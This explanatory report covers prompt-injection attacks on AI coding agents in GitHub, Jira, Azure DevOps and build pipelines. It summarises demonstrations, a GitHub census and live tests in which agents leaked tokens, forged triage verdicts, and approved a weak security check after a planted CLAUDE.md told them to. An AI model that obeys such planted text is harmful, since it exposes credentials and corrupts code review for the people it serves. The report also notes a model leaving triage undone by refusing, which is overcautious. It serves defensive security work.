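The pipeline run could have done more harm than the leak. A company can replace the passwords on a stolen wiki page, but a release to the live payments system may affect customers before anyone notices it.

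The attack depends on several conditions, some of them common:

- The attacker needs an account that can open a pull request in one project. That could be an employee's, a contractor's or a stolen one.
- The reviewer has to use an assistant and have access to something the attacker doesn't.
- The assistant needs tools for pipelines, wiki pages and comments. Microsoft's hosted connector loads all of these by default.
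- The attacker has to know roughly what to ask for, such as the name of the payments project, or have the assistant search for it.
- The model has to follow the instructions, and the reviewer has to miss them. If the host asks for confirmation before each tool call, the reviewer would also have to approve a pipeline run in an unrelated project.

Neither *Invisible Ink* nor *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports how many attempts Manifold needed, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible with two popular agents, but not how reliable it is.

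What the attacker gains depends on the difference between two sets of permissions:

attacker's gain = assistant's reach − attacker's own access

In the earlier example of a developer with six projects, the assistant's reach was 14,400 actions. A contributor with full access to one of those projects can already take 2,400 of them, so steering the assistant would add the other 12,000. An assistant limited to the project under review would give the contributor no extra reach. But it could still approve the contributor's change, which helps if the team doesn't let people approve their own.

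Microsoft acknowledged and triaged Manifold's report. Its connector already marked text from pipelines and wiki pages as untrusted, to help the model tell data from instructions, but the tool that returns pull request descriptions did not. As of 22 July, Microsoft had not released a fix or assigned the flaw a CVE number. It is unclear whether it has done so since, or whether the hosted version has the same gap. A company can check the hosted version by hiding a harmless instruction in one of its own pull requests and asking an assistant for a review.

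### GitHub, Atlassian and GitLost

Three other demonstrations used the same mechanism but needed less from the attacker. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs planted instructions in an issue on a public GitHub project. When the project's owner asked an assistant to look at the open issues, the assistant read the owner's private repositories and put details from them in a public pull request. Anyone with a GitHub account could have written the issue, whereas Rosales's attack needed an account inside the company.

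A month later Cato Networks showed that outsiders can also attack a company whose tracker is private. Atlassian's help desk product turns customers' requests into Jira tickets. Cato planted instructions in one of these requests, and a support engineer's AI assistant followed them, copying internal data into the ticket, where the customer could read it. The attacker had no login to the company's Jira projects and only needed to be able to submit a support request.

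The GitLost flaw, which Noma Security disclosed in July 2026, could be exploited without anyone prompting the assistant. It affected GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs an AI agent in GitHub's build pipelines. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the planted text, fetched data from a private repository and posted it in a public comment. According to *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, the public and private repositories belonged to the same organisation.

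Reports differ on whose fault this was, but their accounts are compatible. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) calls it a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to a misconfigured workflow. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that, according to Noma's researchers, it has no fix in code. No patch can remove the model's tendency to follow planted text, but somebody also chose to let an agent that reads strangers' issues read private code, and a company can reverse that choice.

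The Next Web adds that the attack needed "nothing but a politely worded issue". If so, the attacker may not have needed to hide the instructions. A maintainer who skims dozens of issues a day could easily mistake a malicious request for an ordinary one, particularly if the agent answers it first.

### A census of hidden text on GitHub

Security companies that sell protection against such attacks designed all four demonstrations. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on public GitHub projects to find out how often people plant instructions in practice. Nakibly and Babo work at Radware, another security company, but they have published every finding with their reason for classifying it as they did.

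About 95 million of the items were new issues and pull requests, covering all those created publicly from June to September 2026. The other 47.6 million came from GH Archive, a partial record of GitHub activity, and went back to August 2025. Nakibly and Babo looked for text hidden in HTML comments.

Around 4.9 million items, or 3.4%, contained hidden text, nearly all of it benign. Two language models in turn narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent. In 7,890 of those, the hidden text came entirely from the project's own template, the form that GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and discarded false alarms, tests that owners had run on their own projects, and markers that no AI tool reads. This left 2,281 findings in 435 repositories, or about 16 per million items.

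| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | A form tells agents not to fill in the section meant for a person |
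| Attack | 43 | 2% | A fake note tells a triage agent that an issue has already passed its checks |

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. By this definition, one item in about 3.3 million was an attack.

Automatic detection was poor at finding them. The second model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but only 32 of those were. It put the other 11 real attacks in a different category. Searching for typical phrases did no better. In a separate test, 116 of 123 matches were false alarms, many of them from developers discussing prompt injection or quoting examples. A company that scans its own tracker can expect similar results, especially if its security team files tickets about prompt injection.

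The researchers also checked README files, the introductory pages of projects. Among the two million most popular repositories, only four had an attack in the README, and two of those attacks were copies of the other two. Attacks are probably rarer in READMEs than in issues because a project's maintainers write the README and seldom want to harm their users, while anyone can write an issue that the maintainers' own agents will read.

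### What the attackers wanted

Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted a specific agent that the project ran. Seventeen of these targeted triage agents, which sort and label new issues. Five targeted agents in build pipelines, and two targeted code review agents. The other 19 attacks targeted any coding agent that read the item.

The most common goal, in 19 attacks, was to steal secrets. One issue from July 2026 looked like a bug report about Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. It contained hidden instructions for the duplicate-finding agent to encode its GitHub token and store the result in a variable with an innocent name. Any later step that printed the variable would have leaked the token, and masking would not have hidden it because it was encoded, as in the tj-actions attack.

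In sixteen attacks, the attacker tried to use an agent for a side job. Eleven of these were copies of one issue, which a single account filed in its own repositories. The issue required any agent working on it to give all the account's projects a star, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". Another attacker used a feature request for a small game bot to ask the coding agent to add a million points for the requester and keep this secret from reviewers. This attacker didn't need technical skill, because the bot's owner had an agent turn users' requests into code.

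The remaining eight tried to forge an agent's verdict. In Microsoft's Agent Framework project, someone hid a note in an issue, claiming that it had already been reviewed and instructing the triage agent to report that it had passed. The agent was meant to keep untrusted issues away from other automation, so a successful forgery would have let the issue through.

In nine of the 43 attacks, the attackers had researched the target agent well enough to name its actual tools or output fields. Those details appear only in the project's workflow files, which are public for an open-source project. In a private company, an insider or a thief could get them by reading the pipeline definitions.

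Nineteen attacks targeted projects of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search software company Elastic. That is 44% of all the attacks, or 59% without the account that filed the 11 identical issues. Some of these attackers may have been security researchers hoping for a reward. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo counted these six because the services can also receive real secrets.

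On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, and only one of the attacked projects had removed an item. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but a closed issue keeps its text, so an assistant that searches old issues for similar bugs could still read an attack from last spring.

### Replaying the attacks

The census counted only attempts. To estimate whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 to five models, each playing the kind of agent that the attack targeted. The models could ask to run commands, read files, add labels and post comments, but the tools were fake and only recorded the requests. Each model saw every item twice, once as written and once without its hidden HTML comments. An action counted as a success for the attacker only if the model requested it when the HTML comments were present and not when they were removed.

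| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out 19% of the attacks, one of them only partly. It followed four of the eight that tried to forge a verdict, but only four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. Perhaps adding a label looks like normal triage, while sending a list of settings to an unknown address doesn't. Seven of its eight failures happened when it was acting as a triage agent. These failures matter because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

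Opus never followed an attack, but it gave no answer in 22 of the 43 cases. It also failed to answer in six cases after the researchers had removed the hidden text, so it was sometimes reacting to the visible content. A refusal protects the secrets but leaves the review or triage undone. Someone who wanted to keep an agent from examining a pull request might therefore succeed with an attack that the model recognises.

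When HTML comments were removed, no model followed any of the attacks. Nakibly and Babo found one platform that already removes them, GitHub's cloud coding agent. The attacks failed partly because the census included only instructions in hidden text. Removing comments would not stop a politely worded request in visible text.

Each model answered each item only once, and the researchers wrote approximate instructions for the agents instead of copying each project's own. Forty-three failures in a row are also weaker evidence than they seem. If these attacks were a random sample, a model could still follow about 7% of similar ones, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has probability *p* of working and the attempts are independent, then over *n* attempts

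chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model follows 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one text will probably resist a similar one. But an attacker can test attacks privately on the same model and post only one that works.

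This could explain why Manifold succeeded against two well-known coding agents while four of the five models in the replay resisted every attack. Manifold wrote its text for a particular connector and knew which tools that connector had. Many of the attacks in the census were crude, and developers have trained models to recognise obviously fake system messages. The replay is a good test of models against what people had posted by September 2026, but it is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could write.

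### How to forge an approval

The most common use of hidden text is coordination, not attacks. Developers in 178 projects use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents. In one project, an agent claims an issue by posting a hidden comment, waiting eight seconds and rereading the thread. The agent with the earliest claim gets the job. In other projects, hidden comments record an agent's progress or pass work from one agent to the next.

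Some of these markers carry authority. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, in 10 projects, that recorded an approval, a change that was ready to merge or a bypassed check. Twenty-eight of them belonged to a single family of tools.

Suppose the invoicing company has an agent that reviews pull requests. When it finds no problems, it posts a hidden comment marking a particular commit as approved. A script looks for this comment and merges the change. Anyone who can read the thread can see the format by opening the comment's raw text. A contributor could copy it, insert their own commit's identifier and post it beneath a visible "Thanks for looking at this!" If the script checks only the text, it will merge a change that nobody reviewed.

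Checking who posted the marker prevents this, because GitHub records the author of every comment. Nakibly and Babo recommend this check, but they didn't examine whether the 10 projects already do it. They found no attack that copied a project's real marker. The fake note in Agent Framework came closest, but the note's author had made up the format.

Insiders wrote 94% of the coordination markers, and the projects' own bots wrote another 3%, so developers may have had little reason so far to doubt a marker that looks right. The rate of markers among new issues and pull requests rose from 1.9 per million in June to 10.1 in September, and the number of projects using them rose from 11 to 69. Most of these projects are small and new, with a median of one star, so an attacker would currently gain little from most of them. Attacks would become worthwhile if companies adopted the method for more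 valuable code.

An author check fails if an assistant uses the reviewer's account to approve a pull request without the reviewer deciding to. In Manifold's demonstration, the hidden text contained an instruction for the reviewer's assistant to approve the pull request. Azure DevOps would record such an approval as the reviewer's own vote, and an auditor would find no sign that the reviewer hadn't made the decision.

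Nakibly and Babo also suggest replacing hidden approval markers with a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label. This works only if the project's agents can't set the label themselves. In four of the triage attacks, GPT-5.6 Luna applied the labels the attacker asked for. One of those attacks used fake triage instructions in a Microsoft project to change the labels on a different pull request and conceal the change.

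Hidden text can also mislead reviewers when there is no attacker. In a pull request for pandas-stubs, a Python project, the author hid a plan for splitting up the work and labelled it "invisible to human reviewers". The plan was harmless, but the agent reviewing the pull request was given text that the human reviewer could not see. If the agent then wrote a summary, people reading it could have found statements with no apparent source.

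### How much the rarity should reassure

At a rate of one attack in 3.3 million items, a company whose people and customers create 100,000 issues, pull requests and comments a year would see about one attack every 33 years.

But the average is a poor estimate for a project that attackers have a reason to choose. The census found four attacks on Gemini CLI. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the last of the four was number 28,901. So at least one in about 7,200 of the project's issues and pull requests up to that point was an attack, more than 400 times the average rate. A triage agent that opens every new issue would have read all four, while an assistant that a developer occasionally asks about a single bug would probably have read none.

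The count is also too low, by an unknown amount. It leaves out instructions in plain view, as GitLost's may have been, and anything in code, commit messages or agent instruction files. Coverage of comments is limited because they came only from GH Archive, which in August 2026 held about 2% of the issues that the researchers collected directly. GH Archive has also lacked the text of pull request descriptions since October 2025, so the count would leave out most attacks placed in those descriptions before June 2026. The language models that screened the items may also have missed some attacks, which no person then reviewed.

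None of the data comes from private repositories, Jira or Azure DevOps. A company with a private tracker has far fewer potential attackers than a famous open-source project, and it can identify most of them. That probably makes planted instructions even rarer, except where customers' requests become tickets. But employees and their assistants tend to trust internal text, and an assistant inside a company may be able to read thousands of confidential records, while a triage agent on a public project can be built to need little more than permission to read issues and add labels.

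The demonstrations are therefore a better guide to how much a company could lose, while the census is a better guide to how often people try to plant instructions in public projects. For a private company, the likelihood of an attack depends mostly on who can write text that will be read by an assistant with more access than they have. That includes contractors, customers and anyone who has bought an employee's stolen login.

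## Unattended agents in code review and build pipelines

Projects use unattended agents to label bug reports, review code and repair failed builds. The build pipeline starts an agent on every new issue or pull request, so the agent also reads any that contain planted instructions.

Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, searched GitHub in September and found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in a pipeline. Another 2,200 mention OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 Google's. Some of those files may be inactive, but running coding agents in pipelines is common.

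### What changes when nobody is watching

Suppose the invoicing company publishes a small program that connects customers' systems to its service, and uses an agent to label the issues customers report. If a developer were using an assistant to label an issue and it tried to open a password file, the developer might notice and refuse. In a pipeline, nobody is there to approve or refuse each action, so the company has to decide in advance which tools the agent may use for all future issues.

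The agent also runs in the same environment as the workflow token and the pipeline's other credentials, usually including a key for billing model usage. Ordinary builds use similar credentials but follow a fixed script, while an agent decides what to do next partly based on what it reads.

Outsiders also choose when the agent runs. They can open an issue at night or during a holiday, and try again with different wording if the first attempt fails. On a public project they can read the workflow file first to see which tools the agent has.

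Each run costs the project's owner money too. Isbarov and colleagues filled a pull request description to GitHub's limit and asked for a long answer. With Claude Opus 4.7, this cost the owner $1.11 when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused. A hundred such pull requests would cost at most $111, which is more a nuisance than a danger.

### The Cline compromise

Cline makes a coding agent that developers install on their own machines. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how a different, unattended agent exposed the credentials the company used to publish its coding agent. On 21 December 2025, the company set up the unattended agent, Claude Code Action, to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. Its own token was fairly harmless because that token only allowed it to read the code and edit issues.

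The danger came from the cache, where pipelines keep files to avoid downloading them again for each run. The triage agent shared a cache with the pipeline that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who took control of the agent could replace files in the cache, and the nightly pipeline would then run them with access to the publishing tokens. A list of the agent's tools and permissions would not have shown this.

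Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. But staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the public catalogue of JavaScript packages, and the management page they checked did not show the exposed one. On 17 February somebody used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed openclaw, another open-source program. Cline took about eight hours to replace that version.

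The harm was small because openclaw is legitimate and the rest of the package was unchanged, but the same token could have published malware. Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows, stopped using caches in pipelines that handle publishing credentials, and replaced long-lived npm tokens. When staff replace a credential, they now check that the old one no longer works. The post-mortem explains how an attacker could have obtained the token, but not who did or when.

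### Flaws in the vendors' own agents

Cline had given its agent more freedom than sorting issues required. Researchers found similar weaknesses in agents that the AI companies had configured themselves.

In April 2026 Aonan Guan disclosed an attack he calls Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University planted instructions in issues, comments and pull request titles. Agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub followed these instructions and revealed API keys or other credentials, in some cases in a public comment. Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically, while GitHub's started only after someone assigned it the issue.

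The companies' fixes were narrow. Google added warnings to its agent's standing instructions but left its tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked one command. Guan believes the attack would still work on Anthropic's agent with different text, though he did not try to bypass the fix. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the companies assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. Anthropic had known since October 2025 and rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. The lack of an advisory is a problem for users who fix an action to one exact version, as security guides advise, because they keep its flaws until somebody tells them to update.

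Microsoft (2026) found another flaw in Claude Code Action and reported it to Anthropic on 29 April. Anthropic had confined the agent's shell commands to a sandbox, a closed-off environment without secrets, but the tool for reading files ran outside it. In Microsoft's test, planted text led the agent to read the project's Anthropic API key and print it in an altered form. GitHub's secret scanner missed the altered key, just as log masking misses an encoded password. The agent might also have been able to read other credentials on the runner. On 5 May Anthropic blocked the file-reading tool from accessing certain system files.

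Both of Anthropic's fixes closed a path to the credentials but left the credentials on the same machine as the agent, where another path might exist. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Novee presented more such paths in August, which it had found in the vendors' own repositories with default settings. Anthropic issued several patches and this time assigned a CVE number. Google rated its flaw 10 out of 10 and changed what its agent trusts when no person is present.

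### Eleven attacks on live pipelines

These disclosures show that an attack can work, but they are hard to compare because each researcher used different text and settings. Isbarov and colleagues tested eleven attacks more systematically, on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline.

The researchers ran each test five times. For each run, their software created a new public GitHub repository, installed a workflow based on the vendor's published example, and opened an issue or pull request containing the attack. GitHub then started the real agent on a real runner. Afterwards the software checked what had happened, such as whether a token had appeared in a comment, and deleted the repository.

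Some attacks were designed to steal credentials, and others to get a weakness past review. One was designed to list the owner's private repositories, and one ran up the bill. Every vendor's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as severe. Cline's agent, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, listed the private repositories in response to an issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request.

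For most models, the result depended on where the attacker put the text. The table leaves out the attack on the owner's bill and the tests of Cline's agent.

| Model | Attacks that worked from an issue or pull request description | Attacks that worked from an agent instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
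| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in a description, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted the two instruction files. Those were the newest models tested from their companies. The newest Gemini model followed both files, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

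### Why instruction files are more dangerous

Claude Code Action tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file for agents. The file therefore carries the owner's authority, while a pull request description is only part of the task material.

A contributor can use a pull request to add or change a file that gives the agent instructions. Before the agent starts, the pipeline copies onto the runner the code as it would look after a merge, including the contributor's file. The agent then loads instructions from the change it is reviewing, although nobody at the project has accepted them.

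To check that the location made the difference, Isbarov and colleagues tried the same instructions in a pull request description and in an agent's instruction file. Instructions to reveal Google's API key failed every time in the description and succeeded every time in GEMINI.md, the instruction file for Google's agent. Seven models followed at least one instruction file. In 14 comparisons on those models, the attack worked only from the file in ten and from both places in four.

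The exact wording mattered little in a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had another model write ten new versions of each of two attacks. All the versions in instruction files worked, and all those in pull request descriptions failed.

The same two attacks also worked from an instruction file on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The researchers wrote those workflows themselves, so the result is weak evidence about GitLab's own AI products. But the attack requires only a pipeline that copies a contributor's files and then starts an agent that follows the instructions in them, and a company could easily build one in Azure DevOps.

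By default, GitHub gives public projects some protection by withholding stored secrets from outsiders' pull requests. A review agent that needs a stored key to call its model may not run on those pull requests at all. For their Gemini tests, Isbarov and colleagues switched to a setting that supplies the secrets. Google documents that setting with a security warning. Inside a company, employees and contractors usually work on branches of the same repository, where the default protection doesn't apply.

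An attacker may not need to submit the AGENTS.md file. Novee found that OpenAI's Codex could change it during one stage of an automated workflow and load it in the next, so planted text that influenced the first stage could still affect the agent later. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and now documents the file as untrusted input, but Underhill reports that companies with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

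### How a reviewer stopped flagging a weakness

The most worrying of these attacks targeted the agent's judgement rather than credentials. Isbarov and colleagues submitted a pull request with a new module for a web application. The module was supposed to block forged requests by checking a secret value, but the check took slightly longer when more characters matched. An attacker could measure the delay and work out the secret piece by piece. A comment in the code wrongly described the comparison as safe.

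The researchers first had Claude review the module without an added instruction file, and it flagged the comparison. They then added a CLAUDE.md file saying that another team handled such comparisons in security code. Claude then wrote that the code handled the comparison appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security. Only the file had changed, so Claude could find the weakness but didn't report it in the second review.

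The request in the file looks ordinary. Large companies give security code to specialist teams, and a real instruction file might well tell an agent to leave that code to them. A person who noticed the new file in the pull request might see nothing wrong with it.

### Why a corrupted approval is harder to detect

A stolen credential often leaves evidence. It may appear in a comment or log, and its use from an unfamiliar address can trigger an alert. The company can revoke the credential once it knows which one leaked. A corrupted approval is harder to detect because it looks like any other approval, and reviews often miss bugs even when nobody has interfered.

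The researchers could detect stolen credentials automatically by checking the repository, but they needed a language model to judge whether an attack had changed a review. They then checked every verdict themselves, even though they had planted the weakness and knew where it was. A company wouldn't know which past approvals to examine.

Cline's investigation shows the limits of a normal audit. The company checked that every commit on its main branch came from an authorised team member or from an outside contributor whose change had passed review. This would reveal code that somebody had slipped in without a review, but not code that passed because an attacker had corrupted the review.

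Fixing the damage is harder too. A company that discovers a malicious instruction file would have to re-review every change the agent approved while the file was in force, and some of that code may already have shipped to customers. The company could catch some cases earlier by running important reviews twice, with and without the contributor's instruction file, and comparing the findings. This would double the cost of those reviews and produce false alarms, because a model's reviews vary from run to run.

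An agent can also write the bad code itself. Microsoft describes an attack on a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where an AI bot turned issues into pull requests. The attacker filed what looked like a feature request, and the bot followed it and added hidden code to a page. If a maintainer had merged the change, the code would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the copy to practise. In such a project, the reviewer is the last check before a change is merged. If the reviewer is also an agent, one attacker may be able to influence both.

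### Why simulated tests missed most of these attacks

A company that wants to test its agent will probably use a simulator, which is faster than a real pipeline and can't do any damage. Isbarov and colleagues compared three well-known simulators with their live results on 69 combinations of attack, task and model. The attack worked on GitHub in 14 of these combinations and failed in the other 55.

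| Simulator | Working attacks missed | Failed attacks wrongly predicted to work | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The two simulators that detected nothing had the highest agreement. Since 55 of the 69 attacks failed, a program that always predicted failure would also have scored 79.7%.

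A simulator gives the model prepared answers instead of running its commands. If the model follows an attacker's instruction to look for a token, it may find one on a real runner, because GitHub's standard step for copying the code saves the token there. The simulator has no token, so it returns an empty result and records the attack as a failure, even though the model obeyed. The simulator can also record a success for an attack that GitHub's sandbox or network rules would have blocked, because it has no such rules.

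The percentages would differ for other attacks. Six of the ten kinds of attack in the comparison used something that existed only on a real runner, so the simulators were bound to do badly. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that the simulators' creators had not designed them for build pipelines.

Live testing also ruled out an attack that would have looked serious in a simulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested putting instructions in the error message of a failing test. An agent that repairs failed builds would read them in the build log and move a release label to code nobody had reviewed. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the agent never started because GitHub left out information the workflow needed. The researchers dropped the attack because they were studying outsiders, but it is still a concern for companies because any contractor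 who can push a branch could try it.

### What the defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against the nine attacks delivered by pull request. They also gave the protected agents five ordinary review tasks to see how much each defence reduced the agents' usefulness.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Keep the workflow token out of the copied code | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
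| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files, including CLAUDE.md, before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| The same three, for trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Keeping the workflow token out of the copied code takes one line in the workflow file and had no downside in these tests. It should be routine even in pipelines without an agent, but it doesn't protect other credentials, such as the key for the model.

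Restricting tools stopped the remaining credential thefts, but all four attacks on the agent's judgement still worked because they didn't need tools. Removing Markdown files stopped the three that used instruction files, but it also hides genuine documentation from the reviewer. Google's agent can also load custom commands from another type of file, though the researchers didn't test that route. A company that blocks files by name would have to update its list whenever a vendor adds a new type.

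The result for running the agent only for trusted authors overstates the protection this restriction gives. All nine attacks came from outsiders, so the restriction was certain to stop them. It does not protect against someone using a trusted author's stolen account, or against a malicious instruction file that the project has already merged. In a public project, it also prevents the agent from running on the contributions that most need checking.

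Stopping the agent from merging code limits the damage, but its advice can still be wrong, and the person who makes the final decision may look less carefully after seeing a clean review. GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve each run triggered by an outside contributor, so the maintainer can block an attack by refusing the run. Once a run is approved, the agent is as exposed as before, so this helps only if the maintainer reads the pull request first.

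Microsoft advises against giving a workflow all three parts of the lethal trifecta, one of which it defines as the ability to change something or send data out. Following this rule would have prevented most of the credential thefts described here. But it can still allow corrupted approvals, because a reviewing agent without access to secrets could read a stranger's pull request and approve it.

With only nine attacks and five tasks, one result more or less would change these scores noticeably. The repeated runs are also weaker evidence than they appear. For an attack that never succeeds in *n* runs, the method that Isbarov and colleagues used gives the highest plausible success rate, at 95% confidence, as

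upper limit = 1.96² ÷ (*n* + 1.96²)

If an attack fails in all five runs, the upper limit on its success rate is 43.4%. An attack that works 43% of the time would still fail every run in about 6% of five-run tests. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 380 failures in a row. The zero success rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that an attacker who keeps trying would fail.

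### How well newer models resist

The models in these tests are now several releases old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 in every prompt injection test in the card. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

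Opus 5.5 also has a weakness that could affect unattended agents. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the model resists instructions in web pages and tool results better than before, but it is more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their messages. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5 that developers may need to deal with.

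Many pipelines in effect paste an attacker's text into the prompt. In the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues attacked through descriptions, the model received the contributor's text as part of the user's message. Opus 5.5 might treat this as pasted text and follow it more readily. If so, upgrading to it could make a project easier to attack, unless the project changes the workflow so that the agent fetches the description with a tool. I haven't seen this tested, and a test would be worth running before an upgrade.

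Published figures for how well models resist attacks depend heavily on the kind of test. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card, reports that attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8 when the attacker adapted to the model's responses. In a different test, with Opus 4.8 controlling a web browser, VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attempts succeeded without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks through connectors, so its score isn't comparable with any of these.

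Even the lowest rate leaves some risk when outsiders can start the agent as often as they like. If each attempt independently has a 0.41% chance of success, an attacker who opens 200 issues has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Maintainers would probably notice 200 strange issues from one account, but they might miss them if they were spread over several months and many accounts.

None of these tests appears to cover an instruction file that arrives in a pull request. A model can get better at ignoring strangers' instructions and still obey such a file, because the surrounding software presents the file as the owner's guidance. Preventing this is mainly a job for whoever sets up the pipeline, who can load instruction files only from the branch the project has already reviewed.

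## Leaks without an attacker

An agent can leak what it reads even if it never encounters a planted instruction, because it copies text to several places during ordinary work. Suppose a developer at the invoicing company asks a coding agent why the nightly report failed. The agent opens the build log, which contains a database password. It uses the password in a command to check the database, then explains the failure in a comment on the bug.

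### Where one password ends up

| Copy | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The model and the software that runs it | Until the session ends or the software drops the text to save space |
| Model provider's records | The provider's systems and authorised staff | Whatever the contract allows, often 30 days |
| Transcript on the laptop | The developer, and any program running under the same login | 30 days by default in Claude Code |
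| Saved permission for the command | The same, plus anyone who gets a copy of the project | Until somebody removes it, and longer in old versions |
| The agent's notes | Later sessions, and anyone who can read the notes | Until somebody edits them |
| Comment on the bug | Everyone who can read the bug | Usually for as long as the tracker exists |

The developer will probably notice only the comment. If it doesn't mention the password, they may assume that nothing has leaked.

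Changing the password would make all six copies harmless. That doesn't work for a customer's name or the description of a flaw that will take months to fix, so for those it matters more who holds each copy and for how long.

### What the model provider keeps

Unless the company runs the model itself, the text leaves its network as soon as the agent reads the log, and it may pass through more than one business. eve.gd's *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes a developer who used Claude through Cursor, a code editor from another company. The project's instruction file had a rule against reading the file that held the developer's local secrets. Nothing on the laptop enforced that rule, and Claude read the file and sent the contents to its servers.

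How an AI provider handles the data it receives depends heavily on the type of account. In August 2025 Anthropic announced new terms for personal accounts, including Claude Code sessions run from them. Anthropic can keep chats and coding sessions for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. The change did not apply to business customers.

GitHub made a similar distinction in 2026, when it announced that from 24 April it would train models on the prompts, answers and surrounding code of people with individual Copilot plans unless they opted out. It excluded business and enterprise plans. An employee who uses a personal account while waiting for a company one may therefore put the company's bug reports under consumer terms.

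Atlassian already holds its customers' records. In April 2026 it announced that in August it would start using customer data from products such as Jira and Confluence to improve its AI. The default setting and the options for opting out depend on the customer's plan. A company that forbids its staff to connect any assistant to Jira would still have to check this setting.

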